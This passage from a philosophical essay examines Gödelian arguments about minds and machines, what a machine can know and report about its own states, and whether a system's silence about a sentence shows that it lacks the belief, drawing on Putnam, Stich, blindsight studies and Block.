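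Gödel therefore concluded only that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems that the human mind can never solve. Koellner shows that this disjunction is provable in a formal system with axioms for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove. He adds that results by William Reinhardt and by Carlson rule out any argument within that system for the first alternative alone.

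Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds the same gap in Penrose's main argument of 1994. If our reasoning is a sound formal system F, we should expect to be able to prove "If F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", but not that F is consistent. F might be as complicated as a brain, and it might work like a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no, with no recognisable axioms. We also couldn't discover by introspection which system we were. We might find out from a brain scan, but then we would be using information from outside F.

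Penrose had another argument, which most commentators missed. Suppose I know that I am the formal system F. I also know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. Adding the statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′, which must then be sound too, and I can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But because I know that I am F, I am in effect F′, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose took this contradiction to show that I am not F.

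Chalmers thinks the problem is the claim that I know I am sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he adapted a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that this claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a formal system. He considers any reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, and he makes four further assumptions.

- If the reasoner can establish a sentence, he can establish that he believes it.
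- He can establish that he believes whatever follows by a simple step of logic from what he believes.
- He can establish that if he believes something, he believes that he believes it.
- He can establish that he doesn't believe a contradiction.

Let G be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can argue, "If I believed G, I would believe that I believed it. I would also believe that I didn't, because G is equivalent to my not believing it. I would therefore believe a contradiction. Since I don't, I don't believe G, and so G is true." He has now established G, so he can establish that he believes it. By his own argument, he can then establish that he believes a contradiction, contrary to his fourth assumption.

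Nothing in this derivation refers to printing or computation. Chalmers thinks that the first three assumptions are harmless and that the fourth must be rejected. Perhaps we are sound, but we can't know it "unassailably", that is, beyond any possible doubt. The history of mathematics gives this some independent support. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and its error wasn't found until 1890, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Drew McDermott's reply to Penrose. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by their own standards. This is true, but it doesn't allow them to be certain at any given time that no mistakes remain.

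In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), Wolfgang Schwarz states Lucas's argument in terms of the sentences a person accepts, so output plays no part in it. He then raises a difficulty about knowledge itself, using a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence." If I knew it, it would be true, and so I wouldn't know it. Hence I don't know it, and the sentence is true. But I have just derived it from premises I seem to know, which should be enough for me to know it, even though I have also proved that I don't.

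Schwarz says the easiest way out is to deny that I can come to know this sentence by going through its proof. But Lucas relies on essentially the same assumption when he says that we can see the truth of a Gödel sentence by following Gödel's reasoning. Schwarz's own view is that our concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent and can't support such an argument.

Schwarz also argued that a person who is aware of his beliefs can't consistently believe that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. In April 2026 a commenter pointed out that a person could believe that they are consistent, in ordinary words, without believing the enormous arithmetical sentence that expresses it. Schwarz conceded that there was a gap. The same distinction narrows Chalmers's result, which concerns a reasoner who counts his own consistency among the things he can establish beyond doubt. A machine could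 still record that its derivations have been reliable so far and give this a high probability. But on Chalmers's assumptions, neither a person nor a machine can turn "If I am sound, then G\* is true" into an unassailable proof of G\*.

### An accurate system that has to abstain

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) use Gödel's method to prove a more limited result about AI systems. They presented their paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC).

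| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI system | It takes an instance of a task and either answers or abstains, for example by printing "don't know". |
| Accurate | Every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain. |
| Trusted | A certain group of people assume that it is accurate. |
| Human-level reasoning | If a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving that instance too. |

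Their theorem is that no system can be all three of accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. One of their tasks is deciding whether a program always halts. In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always halts. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, they construct a program that loops forever if A answers that the program always halts, and otherwise halts immediately.

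If A is accurate, it therefore can't answer yes, and the program halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to the same conclusion, but A can't give that answer.

The human's advantage here is an additional premise, that A is accurate, and his proof fails if that premise is false. A could itself prove "If I am accurate, this program halts." In the simplest case, anyone can also settle the question without trusting A by running the program until it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they don't aim to separate human reasoning from all AI, as Lucas and Penrose did, or to show that humans are strictly superior.

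Their definitions concern only what a system answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out the system representing more than it prints. Suppose A has a rule that it always prints "don't know" when a program asks about itself in this way. A can check the rule, derive that the program will halt, note this on its work tape, and then print "don't know". The program responds only to A's answer, so the note doesn't affect it. The note is true, and A didn't need to assume its own general accuracy to derive it. A also remains accurate by the definition, because "don't know" counts as an abstention, not as a claim about A's notes.

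In another version, the question is whether a program halts within T steps. The program asks A this question about itself, and halts shortly after A answers that it won't halt in time. If A gives that answer too early, the program halts within the limit, making the answer false. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate system has to abstain unless it runs for almost T steps, although people who trust the system have a short proof of the right answer.

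If the limit is a million steps, A could have a rule to wait that long before answering such questions. After reading the rule, A could note almost immediately that the program won't halt within the limit. Once the limit has passed, A can print this truthfully, because the program will then halt too late to make it false. For most of the run, A's notes contain a correct answer that would become false if A printed it.

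Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a limit for systems that are only roughly calibrated. If such a system answers "halts" with a certain probability, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability, and likewise for "does not halt". For any such system that always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

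To cover systems that might run forever or make random choices, the argument uses a program that takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a record of a run of the system A on P. If the record is valid and ends with A's verdict that P always halts, the program runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, this program always halts, but A can't output that verdict. If it did, the program would call itself endlessly when given its own text and the record of that verdict.

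The record can include A's notes, but the program checks only the final verdict. We could write a new program that instead searches for the verdict among the marked sentences on A's work tape. If everything A marks there is true, the new program always halts, but by the same reasoning A can never write that fact in its notes. People who trust the notes can prove it, just as people who trust A's answers can prove that the original program halts.

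## What a machine can know and say about its own states

A machine uses information about itself when it checks one of its own rules and then records what a program will do. It might also have information about which control state it is in, which program it is running, or whether the sentences it derives are true. Of these, the control state is the easiest to report.

### Putnam's question

In *Minds and machines* (1960, reprinted in 1975), Hilary Putnam tries to show that the puzzles of the mind–body problem arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure, and so have nothing to do with anything unique about human experience. One of these puzzles concerns privacy. "How do I know Smith has a pain?" is an ordinary question, and the answer might be that Smith is limping, but Putnam calls the question "How do I know I have a pain?" "deviant". Similarly, he argues,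 it is odd to ask of a Turing machine T, "How does T ascertain that it is in state A?", but not odd to ask how T ascertains that some other machine is in state A.

We can see why by changing one line of the counting machine's table. If the machine is in the control state "odd so far" when its work head reaches the marker, it now prints a symbol that means "I am in the state 'odd so far'". Being in that state selects the line of the table that prints the symbol. The machine doesn't inspect its control unit or take any other step to find out its state, so there is no method to describe. To report another machine's control state, it would need a routine that reads a record of that machine's configuration and finds the right symbol in it. We could then ask how the routine works and whether it has made a mistake.

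The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that a person says something looks red because he knows he is having the sensation, whereas a robot's internal state simply causes it to make the sound. Hensel (2008) argues in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* that the objection works only against Putnam's simplest model, the "evincing" model, in which a robot reports pain as soon as it detects a certain state.

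Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, agrees that this model is too simple and describes a more complicated one. His robots speak English and can construct theories, but at first they know as little about their own circuits as an ancient Greek knew about the nervous system. When a switch called flip-flop 72 is on, a robot can say "It looks red." If it has evidence that the object is really another colour, it can say "It looks red, but it isn't really red." But it never says "It looks as if it looked red, but it doesn't really look red", because any state it can't distinguish from looking red counts as looking red. Putnam concludes that the special authority of such statements comes from the rules for using them, and that we don't need the metaphor of "direct" access to explain it.

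A robot can't give reasons for "It looks red", but it must infer "Flip-flop 72 is on" from observations and a theory of its circuits. A robot that knows nothing about flip-flops can report its state in the first way but not the second. Whether a machine can report a state therefore depends on how the state is described.

Putnam answers Baier by considering several accounts of knowing that one has a sensation. Some philosophers equate this knowledge with having the sensation, and others with being able to describe it. Putnam argues that for every sense in which a person can know this, there is an analogous sense in which a robot can. He rejects Gilbert Ryle's view that knowledge is a disposition to speak and behave in certain ways. Putnam holds that someone who knows something will answer questions about it correctly provided he wants to and isn't confused, and wanting is another internal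 state. A robot could therefore have a state that plays the role of knowledge and still say nothing, because it doesn't want to answer. Putnam leaves open whether this would be real knowledge, since he thinks that depends on whether the robot is conscious.

### Rorty's reply

Richard Rorty thought the analogy failed. In *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (1972, reprinted in 2014), he argues that treating mental states as functional states, which we know only by their role in producing behaviour, can't clarify what a mental state is unless we accept something like Putnam's account of privacy in machines. He also argues that no such account will work.

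According to Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, Rorty held that the mental is distinguished by people treating first-person reports of thoughts and sensations as incorrigible, meaning that nobody else can correct them. *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory* (2020) points out that this is a claim about how people currently treat sincere reports. It adds that, for Rorty, reports of beliefs, desires and moods are almost incorrigible. If the mark of the mental is a practice, it could change. For example, people might come to trust a brain scanner more than the person in it.

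By this standard, the counting machine's report is not incorrigible. Suppose its builder mistakenly has it print the symbol for "odd so far" in both the state "odd so far" and the state "even so far". Anyone who has the table and a record of the run can correct the report. A defender of Putnam could reply that the symbol means only "I am in a state that makes me print this symbol." The report would then always be true, but a reader could no longer tell from it which of the two states the machine was in.

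This supports Rorty's doubt that a machine's states are private in the way pains seem to be. It gives no reason to think a machine can't report its states, since a report that others could correct is still a report.

### A machine that reads its own table

A machine may also contain information that exists only in its table of rules. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, describe a way for a machine to read such information. They wanted to build a machine with as few control states as possible, but it had to begin by writing a long string of binary digits on its tape. The obvious method uses one state for each digit, so each state encodes only one digit of information, in the symbol it writes. But the table also specifies which state comes next, and with thousands of states to choose from, that choice can encode much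 more.

Their solution, which develops an idea of Ben-Amram and Petersen, is to store the string in the transitions between states. They call machines that do this "introspective". In one example, they divide a ten-digit string into five two-digit words and give each word its own "data state". The table below shows this for the string 0110110001. The tape has two symbols, *a* for a blank and *b* for a mark. A data state always replaces the symbol it scans with the other one and moves right.

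| Data state | Word it stores | Next state on *a* | Next state on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 00 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 01 | exit | 4 |

To read the word in state 2, the machine puts a *b* on the second square of a blank stretch of tape, returns to the first square and enters state 1. State 1 scans an *a*, writes *b* and goes to state 2. State 2 scans the *b*, writes *a* and goes to state 3. States 3, 4 and 5 each scan an *a* and write *b*, and the machine then leaves the data states with *babbb* on the tape. The number of *b*'s after the *a* gives the word, with one *b* for 00, two for 01, three for 10 and four for 11, so the word here is 10. Another group of control states, the "extractor", counts the *b*'s, records the word, and repeats the procedure for the next data state.

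The extractor itself needs many states, so for ten digits the method adds more states than it saves. But for the 38,864 digits that Yedidia and Aaronson needed, it reduced the number of states from 38,864 to 3,661.

Before the extractor runs, the string is not in the machine's internal state, since it is neither in the control state nor on the work tape. The machine gets it onto the tape by experimenting on part of itself, much as Moore's observer experiments on a box. Once the string is there, a copying routine can print it. This is a limited kind of introspection. The extractor reads the data states but not its own states, and it works only because the builder arranged the data states in a pattern it can decode.

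### A description that fits inside what it describes

A machine cannot keep a complete record of its own internal state by copying it symbol by symbol onto its work tape, because the copy won't fit. At any step, the machine has used only finitely many squares of the tape. If it has used *n* squares, the copy must fit within them. But the copy needs *n* squares for the contents of the tape and at least one more for the control state.

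A coded description can fit, because it can be much shorter than what it describes. "A million strokes" describes a million squares in a few words. It can even describe a configuration that it is part of. By the recursion theorem, we can build a machine that starts with blank tapes, obtains its own table, writes the following on its work tape, and halts:

"The configuration in which the machine with this table halts, if it starts with blank tapes", followed by the table.

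The description is true of exactly one configuration, the one that contains it. It determines every symbol on the tape, including its own, as well as the control state and the positions of the heads. A reader can find these by running the machine from the beginning until it halts. The machine could never write out the result in full on the same tape, because that would be a literal copy of the configuration.

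A machine can't store a copy of its whole internal state inside itself. It can still report that state at a given step by using a copying routine to print it on the output tape, which is not part of the internal state.

### Knowledge as a list

Reports of this kind concern a single step. Logicians such as William Reinhardt, Timothy Carlson and Samuel Alexander, who ask whether a machine knows which program it is, or that it is sound, use a definition of knowledge that covers everything the machine would ever assert. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018), Alexander introduces this definition by imagining that we ask a conscious machine to tell us everything it knows, in the language of arithmetic with an added symbol, K, for "I know that". If we don't interrupt it, its answers form a list that a program can generate. Alexander then sets consciousness aside and identifies the machine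 with the list, so K(φ) is true exactly if the sentence φ appears on the list.

This definition rules out unreported knowledge, because it counts a sentence as known only if it is on the list of sentences the machine reports. Theorems that use the definition therefore can't be evidence that unreported knowledge is impossible. The proofs apply just as well to a machine's internal list, which can include sentences that it never prints.

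Three simple machines illustrate the definition. A machine that lists nothing knows nothing, and is sound because it lists no falsehoods. A machine that lists every sentence "knows" that 0 ≠ 0, so it isn't sound. A machine that lists exactly the consequences of PA is sound, but doesn't know that it is.

Alexander studies machines that know more about themselves. His "knowing machine" knows the axioms of PA and every sentence that is true by its logical form alone. If it knows "if φ, then ψ" and also knows φ, it knows ψ. It knows that it has these abilities. It is also sound, meaning that everything it knows is true.

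### Knowing one's code or one's soundness

There are two further things that a knowing machine might know.

- It might know that it is sound. For every sentence φ, it then knows K(φ) → φ, "If I know φ, then φ is true."
- It might know its own code. We can number all programs, and the code of a machine is the number of a program that generates its list. For some particular number *e*, it then knows, for every φ, "I know φ if and only if program *e* lists φ."

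Alexander proves that a knowing machine can know its own code or its own soundness, but not both. Reinhardt had shown in 1986 that a knowing machine can't know its own code, but Alexander points out that Reinhardt implicitly assumed the machine knows its own soundness.

To see why the two are incompatible, suppose a machine knows both. Let G be a Gödel sentence for the list of program *e*, so that PA proves that G is true if and only if program *e* never lists G.

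1. The machine knows G if and only if program *e* lists G, and program *e* lists G if and only if G is false. So the machine knows G if and only if G is false.
2. Suppose G is false. Then the machine knows G. But whatever it knows is true, so G is true. This is a contradiction, so G must be true.
3. The machine knows every premise used so far, namely its code, its soundness and the theorem of PA about G. It also knows what follows from them, so it knows G.
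4. By step 1, G is therefore false, which contradicts step 2.

Steps 1 and 2 only require the machine to be sound, but in step 3 it must *know* that it is sound, because it goes through the same reasoning itself.

The contradiction disappears if we don't require the machine to know that it is sound. For any number *n*, we can write down a theory that contains logic, PA and the claim "I know φ if and only if program *n* lists φ" for every sentence φ. For each of these, the theory also states that the machine knows it. Some program lists the consequences of this theory. By the recursion theorem, we can choose *n* so that program *n* lists exactly the consequences of the theory about program *n*. The theory's claims about the machine's code are then true, as are its other axioms, so everything on the list is true. The machine knows its own code and is sound, but it doesn't know that it is sound.

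This machine never lists G, although G is true. It does list "If my knowing G would make G true, then G is true." Someone who trusts the machine can therefore conclude that G is true. If we add the statements of the machine's soundness to its list so that it can draw the same conclusion, we change its program. If it still claims to be program *e*, some of its claims about what it knows are now false. If we update the claim to refer to the new program, its list becomes contradictory.

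A machine that knows it is sound requires a different construction. If its axioms include "If I know φ, then φ is true", proving the machine sound seems to require assuming that it is sound. Alexander, following work by Carlson and Stewart Shapiro, avoids this circle by temporarily counting a sentence as known only if it follows from the axioms *and* is true. "If I know φ, then φ is true" then holds by definition, and Alexander checks that the other axioms are also true under this reading. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true, so the extra condition excludes nothing. The machine's knowledge is the list of consequences of its axioms, which includes every sentence of the form "If I know φ, then φ is true".

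### Knowing that one is some machine

The recursion theorem is consistent with this result, even though it lets any program obtain its own table. A machine that knows it is sound could have its complete table on its work tape, and with it the number *e*, but it can't list the sentences that identify its own knowledge with the output of program *e*. It therefore knows its code by the extraction test but not by the list definition, because it has the code without being able to assert that the code is its own.

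A machine can still know that it has a code. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) compares two claims that differ only in the order of their parts.

- There is a program of which I know that it lists exactly what I know.
- I know that there is a program that lists exactly what I know.

Someone who watches a raffle draw from too far away to read the number knows that some ticket has won, but not which one. Reinhardt conjectured that a sound machine could similarly know that it is some machine, without knowing which one, while also knowing that it is sound. Carlson proved this in 2000. The precise statement covers each property of numbers separately. For example, the machine knows that some program lists exactly the Turing machines that it knows will run forever.

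Another machine may know what the first machine can't. Alexander describes results about families of machines, ranked so that every descending chain of ranks ends. In one such family, each machine knows that it is sound and that it has some code. It also knows the exact code of every machine below it and that all of them are sound. So a machine can list both the exact code and the soundness of any machine below it, although the lower machine can't list both facts about itself.

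Fei (2018), in *The Boundary between Mind and Machine*, argues that Reinhardt's theorem refutes Putnam's analogy because a Turing machine can't know which machine it is, and so can't have the self-knowledge that people have. This conflates knowing which state one is in with knowing which machine one is. Putnam's machine reports a single control state, and it needs neither its code nor a proof of its soundness to do that. People don't know which program, if any, would list everything they know either, and a person can know he has a headache without identifying the program of his brain.

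### Answers that are right in the end

The proofs about lists assume that a machine never withdraws a sentence. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Putnam each published a study of machines that, like those Savelyev studied, may change their answers. Only the answer that the machine settles on counts.

The persistent machine described earlier, which runs a stored program step by step, can handle the halting problem in this way. If we read its 0s as "never halts" and its 1s as "halts", it changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every program. This doesn't contradict the undecidability of the halting problem, because the output doesn't show whether a 0 is final. If the program never halts, the machine's answer is right from the start, but we can't establish this by watching the machine for any length of time.

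Yedidia and Aaronson give an example of how long a wrong answer can last. They built a machine to test the conjecture that all perfect squares are less than 5. It ran for 2,895,083,899 steps, or a couple of hours, before it found the counterexample 9 and halted. A second machine that answered "it never halts" until it saw the first one halt would have been wrong for all but the last of those steps.

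Yedidia and Aaronson also ran their main machine, Z, for more than half a day, and it didn't halt. The same guesser would guess that Z never halts, which is presumably right. They attach little importance to the experiment, because they designed Z to be small, not fast. They also designed it so that any proof that it runs for ever would imply that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that Z runs for ever either. So neither watching Z nor reasoning from ZFC can confirm the guess.

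By the algorithmic test, the guesser doesn't know that Z never halts, even if its answer is true and will never change. Its method isn't sound, because it first answers "never halts" for every program, including those that halt. When a program halts, the guesser has seen it happen, so its new answer is knowledge.

The guesser can print its current answer, but it can't in general report that the answer is final. If we could add a routine that eventually printed "This answer is final" for every program, and only when it was true, we could solve the halting problem by waiting for that message and then reading the answer.

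## Whether silence shows that a belief is missing

The guessing machine never prints that its "never halts" answer is final, and here its silence is a fair guide to its ignorance, because it has no general way to find out. An observer might go further and treat any system's silence about a sentence p as proof that the system doesn't believe p. (To believe p is to take it to be true, whether or not it is.) Written out in full, the argument is:

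1. If the system believed p, it would report p in suitable conditions.
2. Those conditions held.
3. The system did not report p.
4. So it does not believe p.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first two premises both use the phrase "suitable conditions". If conditions are suitable whenever someone asks, it is easy to check that they held, but many believers would keep quiet. If the system must also understand the question, want to answer it and have a working connection to its output, the first premise is more plausible but the second is harder to establish. The counting machine can't take questions, so the argument can't show that it has no belief about its tally.

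### Belief as a disposition

Dispositional accounts of belief support the first premise. Just as a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, on these accounts a person believes p if he would speak and act in certain ways when the occasion arose, such as saying "yes" when asked whether p is true. If belief were only a disposition to say "yes", the first premise would be true by definition.

Most dispositional accounts include much more than speech. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, also counts feelings and inferences. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will go there when he wants some, leave milk off his shopping list, and be surprised to find none. A person who did all this but never mentioned the milk would still have most of the dispositions. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that when a person's words and actions conflict, the states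 behind the actions are as good candidates for belief as the states behind the words.

Defining any mental state by what a person would do also faces an old objection. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the desire for a goal can't be a disposition to do whatever leads to it, because the person may not know what leads to it. Similarly, whether someone who believes p will say so depends on his other beliefs and his desires.

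### People who never report their pains

Putnam (1965) makes an extreme version of this objection in *Brains and Behavior*. He argues against logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. He compares pain to a disease. When doctors discovered the polio virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The disease was the cause of the symptoms, and a cause can be present without its usual effects.

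Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince or scream, though they still admit, in pleasant and well-modulated voices, that they are in pain. He then imagines an "X-world" whose inhabitants suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he says nothing.

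The X-worlder believes that he is in pain but never reports it, however often we ask. If asking is enough to make conditions suitable, he is a counterexample to the first premise. If he must also be willing to answer, the first premise can still be true, but the second is false of him because he is unwilling. We couldn't discover his unwillingness from his behaviour alone, since he behaves like someone who has never felt pain. Requiring willingness therefore protects the first premise only by making the argument depend on another hidden state.

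The same can happen in a machine. Suppose a machine stores p on its work tape, uses it in its calculations and has a routine for answering questions. The routine first checks the tape for a certain mark, and if the mark is there, it gives no answer to questions about p. If the mark is there and no instruction ever erases it, the machine will never report p. Putnam (1975) argues in *The mental life of some machines* that logical behaviourism is wrong about believing and preferring even for machines.

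Putnam argues, against a possible behaviourist objection, that we could test whether the X-worlders feel pain by examining their brains. Finding the electrical pattern that goes with pain in other people wouldn't be enough, since an X-worlder's brain might work differently. But suppose human brains gave off "V-waves" that a fairly simple code turned into coherent English, and that the decoded text matched what people said they were thinking. If the same code turned an X-worlder's V-waves into complaints of pain, the result would be very unlikely to be chance.

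This evidence could still mislead us. Putnam adds a second kind of wave, found only in X-worlders, which decodes into boasts that the V-waves are a hoax. These boasts would give us reason to doubt the first result. The simplicity of the code also matters, for the same reason that a report has to use a code fixed beforehand. With a Turing machine, we can check a proposed reading of the notes against the machine's table, which shows how it uses them.

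### Stored information that is not a belief

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes a different reason why people can't report some of their states. A subdoxastic state helps to produce beliefs but isn't itself a belief. One of Stich's examples comes from experiments in which Bela Julesz showed each eye a pattern of random dots. The patterns were identical except that a section of one was shifted slightly sideways. People saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, but couldn't say why. Their visual systems had measured the shift, but only the resulting impression of depth was available to them.

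In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched picture but generally couldn't identify any difference. Stich also cites the stored information about grammar that lets people judge whether a sentence is grammatical even when they can't state the rule.

Stich says beliefs have two features that these states lack. The first is access. A normal adult who believes p, is paying attention and has no wish to deceive will generally say that p is true when asked. The second is inferential integration: a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. He will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if he also believes that the rule belongs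 to English grammar, but not if the rule is merely stored in the part of his mind that processes speech.

These examples refute the claim that a person who can't report some information doesn't have it. That claim is broader than the first premise. The examples don't refute the premise itself, because Stich denies that the unreportable states are beliefs. His first feature is nearly the same as the premise.

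The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people use the stimulation of their retinas to infer how far away things are, and that whatever serves as a starting point for inference is a belief. If so, people have a vast number of beliefs that they could never report, and the first premise is plainly false. Stich accepts that there may be inference at this level but denies that inference involves only beliefs. He thinks the dispute is about more than the word "belief", because psychologists would still need some term for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

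Stich also makes an exception for the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts describe. If a mechanism actively blocks a person's access to a state, we might still call that state a belief. This exception fits the machine that reasons with Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but prints only what it can derive without that statement. Con(PA) can combine with any other sentence on the machine's internal list, and it would reach the output if the machine had no filter. Apart from the question of consciousness, it resembles a blocked belief. The secret in Schnorr's machine is more like a subdoxastic state, because the machine uses it in only one calculation.

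A later essay on the Brains Blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, separates Stich's two features. It describes a hypothetical person who is ready to judge that a rule of grammar is true and believes that if the rule is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This person would pass a test based on reports, even though the state he reported played almost none of the roles of a belief.

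### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they are blind in part of their visual field, yet respond correctly to things shown there. In *Looking back*, Weiskrantz (2010) recalls how he and his colleagues came to study this "blindsight" in a patient known as D.B., who had lost the left half of his visual field after surgery. A surgeon had noticed that D.B. could find an outstretched hand in the blind area surprisingly well. The researchers then had D.B. choose between fixed alternatives, guessing if necessary, a method designed for animals because they can't describe what they see.

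In the first experiments, published in 1974, D.B. pointed accurately at lights he said he couldn't see and distinguished an X from an O well above chance, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (Overgaard and Mogensen, 2014). Three decades later, Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz tested him with a small, faint patch of stripes that appeared during one of two intervals (*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, 2007). D.B. pressed one button to say which interval had contained the patch, then another to say whether he had been aware of anything at all.

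| Arrangement of trials | Correct in the blind field | Correct in the sighted field | Awareness reported in the blind field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each field tested separately, 30 trials per field | 87% | 50% | On 80% of trials |
| Both fields mixed, 50 trials per field | 84% | 56% | None |

Random guessing would pick the right interval about 50% of the time. The patch was so faint that D.B. did no better than that in his sighted field, and neither did six people of similar age with normal vision. In the mixed trials, he chose the right interval for 42 of the 50 patches in his blind field while reporting no awareness of them. Anyone who relied only on the awareness button would have concluded that he had no information about those patches.

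It doesn't follow that D.B. had an unreported belief. He described himself as guessing, and a guess can be right without the guesser believing it. Another patient, G.Y., could correctly report a stimulus in his blind field without awareness. *The nature of blindsight* recounts that he did no better than chance when he had to give the opposite answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. Someone who believed that the arrow pointed left could easily have followed that instruction. The information guided one kind of response but wasn't available for general reasoning, so it looks more like one of Stich's subdoxastic states. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, uses "access-consciousness" to mean availability for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action.

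A patient may also fail to report an experience because of how researchers ask about it. When a patient called GR had to answer yes or no to whether she saw a figure, she usually said no for one part of her visual field, yet identified the figures there more often than chance. When she was given a four-point scale from "not seen" to "clear image", she reported many vague experiences. Overgaard and Mogensen explain that her accuracy then matched her reports as closely in that part as in the rest of her visual field. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* found that another patient, SL, did no better than chance when she reported no experience, judging the orientation of a stimulus correctly on 55% of those trials.

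Reluctance to say "yes" doesn't explain every case. G.Y. did lean towards "no", and *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* notes that this bias disappeared when he was asked to guess when unsure. But even after correcting for bias, researchers found him more sensitive in forced choices than in yes-or-no tests. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes a control for stray light that might have reached the healthy part of the visual field. Patients couldn't detect a light that fell on the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but detected the same light in the damaged field around it. Weiskrantz adds that only a minority of the patients tested have shown blindsight.

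A system can fail to report something when asked one question and reveal it when asked another. "Did you see anything?" and "Was it in the first interval or the second?" set different conditions, so the second premise of the argument from silence has to specify which conditions held.

### Shoemaker's argument against self-blindness

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker defended a closer connection between having beliefs and being able to report them. In papers from the 1980s and 1990s, he argued that there could be no one like George, an imaginary "self-blind" man. George is rational, has normal intelligence and understands what beliefs are, but he can find out what he believes only as other people can, by observing his behaviour.

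George can say "It is raining" when he believes it. Since he is rational, he can also see that asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" would be absurd, even though the sentence could be true (a puzzle known as Moore's paradox). So if he is ready to answer yes to "Is it raining?", he will see that he should also answer yes to "Do you believe it is raining?" He will also see that other people can cooperate with him better if he tells them what he believes. George will therefore talk about his beliefs as everyone else does, and Shoemaker concluded that we would have no reason to call him self-blind.

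One could reply that George might say all the right things without knowing that they are true. This reverses the case of Putnam's X-worlders, who have pain without pain behaviour. A functionalist could answer that if George also reasons and plans like someone who knows his own beliefs, nothing is missing. This is a better answer, but it relies on George's inner workings as well as his speech.

Another reply starts from Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks you whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, not about yourself. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe p. The rule explains how George could know his own beliefs. But following a rule is a process that can break down, so a person might reason well about the weather and other people's minds and still fail to apply this one. The dispute is over whether he would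 still count as rational.

Even if Shoemaker is right, his argument covers only part of the first premise. George can already say "It is raining", and the argument is about whether he can add "I believe it is." It gives no reason to think that everyone who believes it is raining can say so. It also concerns a general inability to know one's beliefs, so it doesn't rule out particular beliefs that a person has repressed.

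Shoemaker's conditions don't hold for every machine. The counting machine has no concept of belief and no general ability to reason. A theorem-proving machine may reason well about numbers in a language that has no word for belief, so it isn't irrational for failing to say "I believe that 7 is prime". Even a machine with a word for belief might apply the word only to other machines.

If the machine has a routine that answers "Is p true?", a builder could easily make it report its beliefs by having it run the same routine for "Do you believe p?" and print the same answer. The machine would then report its beliefs as reliably as George does, but it would do so because of one extra instruction. The builder could have left that instruction out without affecting how the machine reasons about anything else.

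### Correct reports from a lookup table

A report may not prove that a belief is present, just as silence may not prove that one is missing. Block made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length, an enormous but finite number. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

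Block held that a machine that only looks up its replies would have no more intelligence than a toaster, even if those replies were as sensible as a person's. He argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, not only on how good they are. Nobody could build such a machine, because even ten remarks, each chosen from a thousand possibilities, can form 10³⁰ different sequences. In practice, a long and sensible conversation is therefore good evidence that a system is doing more than looking up replies.

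A small version of his machine is easy to build. For inputs of four binary digits, we could store a list of sixteen answers, such as "1011: three", and have a machine print the one that matches its input. It would report every tally correctly without counting anything. Someone who judged by output alone would conclude that this machine had counted and that the counting machine, which counts but reports no tally, had not.

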